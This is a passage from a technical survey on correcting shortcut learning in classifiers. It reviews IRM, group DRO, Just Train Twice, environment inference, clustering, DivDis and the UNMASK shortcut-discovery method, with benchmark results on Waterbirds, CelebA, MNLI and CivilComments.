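IRM can fail to reject shortcuts when it has too few training environments. Suppose two shortcuts have average values of 1 and 2 for the positive class in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second, with the signs reversed for the negative class and the same amount of noise throughout. Each shortcut is unstable, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, so IRM does not rule it out. In a new environment where both correlations reverse, a model that uses the sum will usually be wrong. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because it would average 4 there.

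For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictors nearly minimise the penalised objective and almost match the invariant predictor on the training distribution, yet behave like ERM almost everywhere in a sufficiently different environment. If the shortcuts' correlations with the label reverse there, accuracy is close to zero. A low value of the objective therefore does not guarantee invariance, though the proof does not show that training will find such a predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and digit shape the unstable one.

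### IRM on text in 2026

The strongest recent results in IRM's favour come from text. Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on three classification tasks: whether a book review is helpful, what a news article is about, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts by inserting a word linked to the label, by having a hidden variable affect both the label and the inserted text, or by selecting examples so that a feature already in the text agreed with the label more often than it should. The strength of the shortcut differed between two training environments, and the test set reversed its link to the label.

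| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews, ERM / IRM | News, ERM / IRM | Film plots, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases. On data like the training data it did worse by 2 to 12 points, as usually happens when a model gives up a useful predictor. IRM's advantage tended to grow with the difference between the two environments. When the environments do not differ, the penalty cannot identify the shortcut and IRM is no better than ERM.

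The researchers then studied a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in 397,000 online biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the correlation was reversed in testing, average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar descriptions, where a model is more likely to rely on gender. Even so, IRM's accuracy was only 47.1% on attorneys and paralegals, one of the most similar pairs.

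A last experiment, which linked the names of two actors to positive and negative film reviews, shows how much IRM's results depend on λ. When the actor's name pointed to the wrong answer, ERM's accuracy fell from 75.9% on the unmodified reviews to 57.4%. With λ = 100, IRM's fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but IRM was less accurate than ERM on the unmodified reviews and over the whole test set (70.4% compared with 73.9%). A weaker penalty of λ = 10 raised IRM's accuracy over the whole test set to 74.5% but left much of the reliance on the names in place.

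These results are compatible with the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since most of the experiments involve one shortcut and two environments. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, which avoided the memorisation that large networks are capable of. They did not compare IRM with group DRO. That comparison would be informative because they built the environments by varying a chosen shortcut, and a developer who can do that could usually label the groups instead. They cite an earlier study by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM helped little when the environments were MNLI's existing genres, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

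### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

IRM's early success on Colored MNIST did not carry over to a broader comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight special methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks and always testing on an environment absent from training. Every method had the same network, image augmentation and number of tuning attempts. No method's average accuracy was more than one point above ERM's. With tuning on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO, with environments as groups, 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. *ERM++* (2023) later reported that further tuning of ERM beat all the recent special methods on the same datasets.

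How the researchers chose the settings mattered more than which method they used. The results below are for Colored MNIST, averaged over the three possible test environments.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment at a time, held out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

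Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) had a clear advantage only when the researchers tuned it on data from the environment it was meant to generalise to. Settings that make the model use colour score better on validation data from the training environments, because colour predicts the label there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

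This is limited evidence about shortcuts. In the other six datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look, for example photographs and cartoons, and not in which features predict the label, so a method for removing shortcuts has little to remove.

Idrissi and colleagues made a similar comparison on the standard shortcut datasets. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The last column shows the average when they chose by ordinary validation accuracy instead.

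| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average if chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported, and it closes most of the original gap with group DRO. The special methods still do better on the other datasets, with group DRO gaining 10 points on MNLI. But ERM models selected using group labels did better on average than group DRO models selected without them. If a developer can get only a few group labels, they are therefore best used in a validation set, either to choose between models or to retrain the last layer.

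### Several known shortcuts

These methods correct only for the shortcuts that the groups, environments or bias-only model represent. Correcting one of several shortcuts can increase a model's reliance on the others. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes this finding to Li et al. (2023), who are not the Li and colleagues who studied non-robust features. Khani and Liang had found a milder form of this effect when they removed hair colour from the inputs of their lipstick classifier.

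A log-odds calculation shows how severe the effect can be. Suppose a core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time (log-odds 1.10), shortcut A 90% of the time (2.20) and shortcut B 80% of the time (1.39), and that the three are independent given the label. A developer who knows only about A balances the training data so that A no longer predicts the label. The table shows the accuracy of the best predictor before and after balancing, on test data with the original proportions.

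| Test examples | Before balancing A | After balancing A |
|---|---|---|
| A agrees with the label | 95% | 80% |
| A disagrees with the label | 60% | 80% |
| B agrees with the label | 97.5% | 100% |
| B disagrees with the label | 67.5% | 0% |

The correction raised accuracy on the worse of the groups defined by A from 60% to 80%, so it worked by that measure. But before the correction, A often tipped the prediction against shortcut B. Without A, B outweighs the core feature in every example, and the model misclassifies every example on which B is wrong.

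Developers who know about several shortcuts can define groups by all of them, but each new yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups, and the smallest become tiny. If Waterbirds had a second shortcut that disagreed with the label in 5% of the images, independently of the background, both shortcuts would fail on only about three of its 1,113 waterbird images. CivilComments records mentions of eight identities. Combining them all with the label would give 512 groups, but in practice researchers evaluate 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. When Idrissi and colleagues trained models with group DRO on this dataset, they merged the identities into a single attribute that records whether a comment mentions any of them.

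Coarse groups may still be good enough, since Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO could maintain high worst-group accuracy in supplementary experiments with imperfectly specified groups. A product of experts avoids the crossing, because developers can add the log-odds of one bias-only model for each shortcut. In the example above, models for A and B would together supply 2.20A + 1.39B, leaving only the core feature for the main model to learn. This is exact only if the shortcuts are independent given the label. If they tend to occur together, the sum counts their shared evidence twice, and the main model compensates by learning to use the shortcuts in reverse.

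## Correcting shortcuts without knowing what they are

Group labels, environments and bias-only models all reflect what developers already know about a shortcut. If nobody has identified the shortcut, the information needed to correct it has to come from another source, because the training inputs and labels alone are not enough.

### What the training data cannot reveal

Suppose shape agrees with the label in 75% of a dataset's examples and colour in 85%, independently given the label. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two worlds that would both produce this dataset. Each world has two equally large environments, whose examples are pooled without a record of which environment each came from.

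| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Shape | Colour |
| Shape agrees with the label, by environment | 75% / 75% | 80% / 70% |
| Colour agrees with the label, by environment | 80% / 90% | 85% / 85% |
| Pooled data: both agree | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Pooled data: only shape agrees | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Pooled data: only colour agrees | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Pooled data: neither agrees | 3.75% | 3.75% |

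The pooled data have the same distribution in both worlds, so no algorithm can determine from them which world they came from, and collecting more examples would not help. But the right model differs between the worlds. Suppose that in a new environment the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A model that uses colour would then be right 10% of the time in world A and 85% in world B, while one that uses shape would be right 75% of the time in A and 10% in B.

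Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this example. Whatever the true division into core features and shortcuts, a different division produces exactly the same pooled distribution but counts a true shortcut as a core feature. A method that works without further information must therefore assume something about what shortcuts are like.

### Extra information that is sufficient

Lin and colleagues then asked what extra information would solve the problem. They consider a variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method uses Z to divide the data into environments, looking for the division in which the model's features appear least stable, and trains the model to do well despite it. Let H(Y | …) be the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any model could reach by predicting the label Y from the things listed. Z has to meet two conditions:

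1. Once the core features are known, no division of the data by Z helps to predict the label: H(Y | core, division) = H(Y | core).
2. For each shortcut, some division by Z does help: H(Y | shortcut, division) is lower than H(Y | shortcut) by at least some fixed amount.

In world A, a record of the environment meets both conditions. The lowest loss from shape is 0.562 with or without the record. The lowest loss from colour is 0.423 without it and 0.413 with it, and this small difference identifies colour as the shortcut. Lin and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for their method to find the core features, and that the method fails if either is violated.

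The first condition rules out dividing the data by label. If one environment held all the cows and the other all the camels, the environment would reveal the label, and even the animal's shape would seem unstable. A method that can freely assign training examples to environments has the same problem.

In practice, how well the method works depends on which variables are available. On a CelebA task where the label was smiling and the shortcut was gender, worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ERM. The new method also got 47.6% when Z was one other attribute of the person, but it got 67.3% when Z was seven other attributes. IRM, which received gender itself, got 75.0%. In land-cover classification from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, using location as Z raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.1%. Using climate variables raised it only to 62.5%, probably because climate is itself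 evidence about land cover, which violates the first condition.

### Learning from the errors of a biased model

Most methods for unknown shortcuts instead assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, as it often does. The first model's mistakes should then be mostly minority examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a simple procedure:

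1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Make a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on the new set with ERM.

The first model must stop early, because a large network would eventually classify every training example correctly and leave the error set empty.

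In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 950 of them, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. The first model names the animal that usually appears on the background in 98% of each group, and λ is 30.

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 950 | 50 |
| Misclassified by the first model | 19 | 49 |
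| Copies of the misclassified photographs | 570 | 1,470 |
| Copies of the others | 931 | 1 |
| New training set | 1,501 | 1,471 |

The minority has grown from 5% of the data to 49% without anyone labelling the backgrounds. The final model can no longer do well by using the background alone.

This depends on how closely the first model follows the shortcut. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for the minority's share of the error set. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the data, and the first model departs from the shortcut in a fraction ε of each group, the share is

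(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, as in the example, it is 72%. With ε = 0.2 it falls to 17%, and with ε = 0.5 it is 5%, no better than picking examples at random.

On Waterbirds, the error set matched the minority groups less closely than in the invented example. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but by Liu and colleagues' figures, the two minority groups together made up only about 46% of it. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model often got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so including them helped. Replacing each example in the error set with another from the same group made little difference (86.0%). So the method seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups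 rather than by finding informative individual examples.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had used a similar idea, but trained two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of cross-entropy, so examples that the network already gets right count for more. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.1. The second network trains with cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

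loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 50%. An example then has a weight of 0.07 if the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and a weight of 0.77 if it gives 10%.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021, which are now mainly of historical interest. All the methods were tuned using group labels on a validation set.

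| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the average gap between ERM and group DRO. The gain was smallest on MNLI, where the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

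The assumption holds very well for some artificial shortcuts. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), a network trained for one pass on coloured digits made predictions that closely matched the colour. The researchers used these predictions in place of colour labels to extract a less biased subnetwork. When colour agreed with the label in 99.7% of the training images, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 90.4%.

### When errors do not point to the minority

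Early errors do not reveal a shortcut that is harder to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit nearly always went together, then tested them on images where the two were unrelated. Networks trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Networks trained to recognise the colour reached 99.97%, compared with 100%. In the colour task, the exceptions in the training data had almost the same loss as the other examples throughout training, so a list of early errors would not have identified them.

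That case is harmless, since ERM already works. A shortcut that a network learns late but then relies on is more worrying. One example is the watermarks that Marty and colleagues found networks using only when the dataset was large. A briefly trained model would not have learned the watermark yet, so its errors could not reveal it.

Mislabelled examples cause a different problem, because networks also tend to learn them late and so they end up in the error set. Suppose that 40 of the 950 photographs with a usual background have the wrong label, such as a cow on grass labelled "camel". The first model predicts the correct animal for nearly all of them, which counts as a mistake because it doesn't match the label. With λ = 30, about 39 of the 40 are copied 30 times, and the share of wrong labels among photographs with a usual background rises from 4% to 45%.

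Group labels would not prevent mislabelled examples from getting extra weight. Groups are defined by the label, so a cow on grass labelled "camel" belongs to the group "camel on grass", and balancing the groups would give it extra weight. This matters for CelebA, where Puli and colleagues found wrong hair-colour labels among the misclassified photographs. One remedy is a small reference set with dependable labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses such a set to reweight the training data and reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds. That accuracy fell to 82.5% when 30% of the class labels in the reference set were wrong.

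### Inferring environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a biased model, but use it to create the environments that IRM needs:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments.
3. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to make the IRM penalty on the reference model as large as possible.
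4. Train a new model on the inferred environments, with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only the shortcut, the most extreme split puts all the examples whose shortcut agrees with the label into one environment and the rest into the other. In the earlier Colored MNIST calculation, colour agreed with the label for 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, and a colour model's penalty was 0.015λ, where λ is now the strength of the IRM penalty. With agreement of 100% and 0% instead, the same model's penalty is 2.24λ, about 150 times as large, while a shape model still has no penalty.

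This may be why Creager and colleagues got higher test accuracy on Colored MNIST with inferred environments (68.4%) than with those supplied with the dataset (65.5%). On Waterbirds, inferring environments and then applying group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%.

But if the reference model uses the core feature, the same procedure makes that feature look unstable and removes it. Lin and colleagues showed this with a reversed Colored MNIST, built like world B, where colour is the core feature and shape is the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in a test environment where the shortcut agrees with the label 10% of the time.

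| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM learned mostly colour in both datasets, since colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. Environment inference then moved the model from colour to shape, which was the right correction in the first dataset but badly wrong in the second. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, did well in both.

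Creager and colleagues had found the same weakness when they varied the proportion of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, ERM learned colour, and environment inference did at least as well as IRM. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned shape and generalised well, but environment inference failed. The method worked at every noise level when they supplied a reference model that used only colour, but writing such a model requires knowing the shortcut.

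### Clustering examples into groups

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups in a network's internal features instead of its errors. They argue that if two groups had the same distribution of features in the last layer, the network would have to be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the groups are at least partly separable. Their method, GEORGE, works as follows:

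1. Train a network with ERM and record its last-layer features for every training example.
2. Compress the features to fewer dimensions and cluster the examples of each class separately. An automatic score chooses the number of clusters, and a further step splits large clusters to find small groups inside them.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
4. Keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

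Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Using the true group labels gave 89.3% on CelebA, so most of the possible gain was missing there. Partial separation of the groups is not enough for accurate clusters. In every run, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they made up as little as 14% of that cluster.

Better features solved this on CelebA. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of BiT, a large pretrained image network, blond men made up at least 93% of their cluster and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But on the other datasets, BiT's features gave worse results than the ERM network's features. A developer without group labels would struggle to know which features to use. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) therefore proposes candidate groupings from several sets of features and tests each grouping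 in the features of the model that needs correcting.

Inferred group labels can be very inaccurate for minority groups, whose examples matter most. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. The labels for minority groups were correct as little as 20% of the time.

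Clusters can be useful for measuring a network's performance even when they don't help improve it. In a dataset of skin lesions, about half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The ERM network had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 on lesions that had needed a biopsy. In 70% of runs, the clustering separated out the biopsied lesions, although they were not one of the groups it was meant to find. The AUC on these lesions was almost the same after retraining (0.876) and with group DRO using true labels (0.875), which suggests that they are hard to classify for reasons other than their rarity.

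### Training models that disagree

The methods so far have to guess which feature is the shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, avoid guessing by learning several solutions and asking for a few labels to choose between them. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used:

1. Build a network with shared lower layers and two or more output heads.
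2. Train every head to classify the labelled data correctly, and at the same time make the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data as close to statistically independent as possible.
3. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and have a person label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that classifies these examples best.

If every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, one head can learn to recognise the animal and the other can learn to recognise the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is then enough to determine which head to keep. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because that label is extra information.

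Lee and colleagues aim for independence because two heads that always disagree can rely on the same feature, with one reversing the other's answer. They tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the label perfectly in the training set. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with 16 labels. Two networks trained independently, with the better one chosen in the same way, reached 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

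DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the features are not strongly correlated. Suppose that shape and colour each have two equally common values. If they match in half of the unlabelled images, a shape head and a colour head are independent, so their mutual information (the measure of dependence that DivDis minimises) is 0. If they match in 95%, it is 0.49. If they never match, it is 0.69, the same as for two identical heads, so the training objective discourages the pair of heads that the developer wants. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found in experiments that the performance of both DivDis and D-BAT, a related method that trains models one after another to disagree, depends heavily on how the shortcut relates to the label in the unlabelled data. Neither method was best in every case.

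### Choosing settings when group labels are missing

Many methods described as working without group labels use them to choose settings. For Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues chose the combination of first-run length, λ, learning rate and weight penalty that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The next table shows test worst-group accuracy when the settings were chosen this way and when they were chosen by average validation accuracy.

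| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group / by average | CelebA, by worst group / by average |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% / 44.1% | 77.2% / 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% / 62.5% | 81.1% / 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% / 81.0% | 55.0% / 55.0% |

When tuned without group labels, both methods based on a biased model did worse than ERM tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to longer training and weaker penalties, which let a network memorise the exceptions. DivDis lost much less accuracy without group labels, but it had the labels for the examples it chose, and on CelebA it was far below the other methods' best results.

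Using group labels to choose models is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method it compares by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to train without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but the results do not show how well the methods would work for a developer who did not know about the shortcut.

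Fairly few labels can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%. Very small sets are noisy, since one mistake in a group of seven images changes the accuracy by 14 points. In experiments with 260 training examples, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that choosing settings by the worst group's loss could lead to a higher worst-group loss than choosing them by total loss.

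A validation set can also carry information about the shortcut without any group labels. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears on land and water equally often, so a model that relies on the background gets a low score. When Sohoni and colleagues used this set to choose the model, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 83.3%, nearly the 83.8% they got by choosing with the true group labels. It fell to 76.2% when they weighted the set to match the training proportions. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 89.3% on Waterbirds without group labels, and attributes this to a validation set that resembles the test set. Someone who does not know about the shortcut could get such a set only by collecting data where the model will be used.

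### Latent groups in 2026

Garg and colleagues tried to avoid using group labels in both training and model selection. Their neural classification tree begins like Just Train Twice, with a network trained for one to three passes. It then splits each class into an "easy" branch, for examples the network got right, and a "hard" branch for the rest. With two classes this gives four categories, and the network trains further to predict them. The method can repeat the split if that helps. For a new image, it predicts the class of the category with the highest output.

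To choose settings, they sort the validation images by the category the network predicts and use the lowest accuracy among the categories as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. The table compares the results with earlier ones they cite. ExMap, from 2024, clusters heatmaps and then retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% |
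| ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification tree | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The CelebA result is more convincing because the groups have roughly the same proportions in its validation set as in its training set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only about three points below group DRO's, although average accuracy fell from 95.7% with ERM to 88.4%. The hard branches contained 73% of the blond men in CelebA. In Waterbirds, they contained 74% of the waterbirds on land and 82% of the landbirds on water.

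*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies on four benchmarks that are 0.7 to 4.7 points higher than those of the best earlier methods that don't use group labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained network without retraining it. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, which are far smaller gains than those from methods that retrain.

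The tree still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature. Garg and colleagues also tested it on separating the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digit 8 rare in training. The briefly trained network already recognised many of the 8s, so some of them went into the easy branch. During training, the substitute score followed true worst-group accuracy less closely than it had on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.92. The tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as ERM's 93.9%.

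## Finding and naming unknown shortcuts

Once developers can name a shortcut, they can annotate it in the data and use methods that need group labels, such as group DRO and last-layer retraining. To identify an unknown shortcut, they have to propose a candidate, show that it correlates with the label in the training data, and show that the trained model depends on it.

A correlation with the label is not enough to identify a shortcut, because a word can predict the label well without affecting a model trained on the same data. The model may, for instance, get the same information from other words. Correcting for the correlated word then achieves little.

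People have usually proposed the candidate shortcuts, as with the overlap rule in MNLI and the inverted X-rays at Mount Sinai. In August 2026, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava published *UNMASK*, a method for text classifiers that uses a language model to propose them and also automates the other two steps.

### Candidates written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 training examples from MNLI and showed them in small batches, without their labels, to the language model GPT-4o. They asked it for surface patterns that recur across the examples but are not needed for the task. For each pattern, they also asked for a one-line Python test that returns true or false for any sentence pair. The test for negation, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "never", "no" and "didn't".

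A description like "the hypothesis is much longer than the premise" is open to interpretation. A test for more than 1.5 times as many words always gives the same answer, so the researchers could reuse it to compute statistics, check edited sentences and sort the training data into groups. They reduced 625 candidates to ten as follows:

1. Merge candidates with nearly identical descriptions, which leaves 395.
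2. Have a second language model, Qwen3-32B, compare what each test does with its description, have GPT-4o rewrite the faulty ones, and drop those that are still wrong. This leaves 301.
3. Merge similar candidates that are true of largely the same examples, which leaves 172.
4. Measure how strongly each remaining pattern is associated with each label, and keep the ten best.

The measure of association is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. About 53% of the pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. The odds of contradiction are therefore 1.13 and 0.39, and the odds ratio is about 2.9.

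Testing 172 patterns against three labels gives 516 combinations, and about 26 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. They also required each association to reappear in the 30% of examples they had set aside. To choose among the remaining associations, they gave equal weight to the odds ratio, how many examples of the label contain the pattern, and how often examples with the pattern have that label.

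The final ten include three versions of word overlap (for entailment), several patterns with negation (for contradiction) and long hypotheses (for neutral). Earlier researchers had found these artifacts by hand, so the method can recover real ones. But MNLI is an easy test of discovery, because GPT-4o's training data very probably included papers about these artifacts.

### Testing whether the model uses a pattern

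A first screen needs only existing data. It checks whether the model predicts the label a pattern points to more often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label than on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing does not prove that the model uses the pattern. For example, sentences with a negation may resemble contradictions in other ways, and the model could be responding to those.

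Ravuru and Srivastava therefore changed the sentences and measured the effect:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern, changing as little as possible and keeping the correct label.
2. The Python test checks that the pattern is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told which label it should have. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4o tries again.
4. The researchers compare the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label before and after the edit.

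They counted a pattern as used if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Points to | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Used by BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes / yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes / yes |
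| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes / yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes / no |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes / no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no / no |

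BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. A pattern's odds ratio poorly predicted whether the models used it. Both models used negation, which had the lowest odds ratio of the ten, and neither passed the threshold for the pattern with the highest.

That last result is weaker than it looks. The test had only 27 distinct sentence pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the fall for some patterns that counted as used. The researchers calculated that a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The evidence that RoBERTa does not use the "there is" pattern is stronger, because the probability barely changed across 78 pairs.

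A person checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But one published example passes the test and still contains a negation. In the original hypothesis, no temples in Nepal take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style, and in the edited one they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the test counts the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, edits like this understate its reliance on negation.

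Other edits overstate a pattern's effect. Several patterns often occur in the same pair, and GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that any edit changes something else in the sentence.

In sentiment classification, by contrast, BERT used none of the patterns tested. The statistics selected ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews. Nearly all were lists of opinion words such as "superb" or "terrible", and the average odds ratios were about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT's probabilities moved by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since opinion words express what the classifier is supposed to measure.

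The design of the edits helps explain this result. An edited review has to stay positive or negative, so other wording must carry the opinion, and BERT can evidently classify reviews from that wording too. The test detects reliance on particular words beyond their meaning. When the researchers corrected a model for the opinion words despite this result, its accuracy hardly changed (91.9% instead of 92.1%). They ran the sentiment experiments only once, with one model.

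### Using the patterns to correct a model

The Python tests can also replace group labels. On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, *UNMASK* again produced ten patterns. Six contain identity words and together cover six of the eight identities that people labelled in the dataset, all except "male" and "female". The other four include frequent use of "you", interjections and derogatory terms.

Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of the patterns to build balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on them. They left out interjections, which failed a stricter test that removes one pattern at a time. For comparison, they built groups in three simpler ways.

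| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten single words with the strongest statistical association | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words, after the statistical filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the filters | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| Full method | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The new result varied by about two points between runs, so it suggests that the discovered groups did as well as the hand-labelled ones, but not that they did better. The ten single words were all insults, which helps explain why they made poor groups for a shortcut that involves identities.

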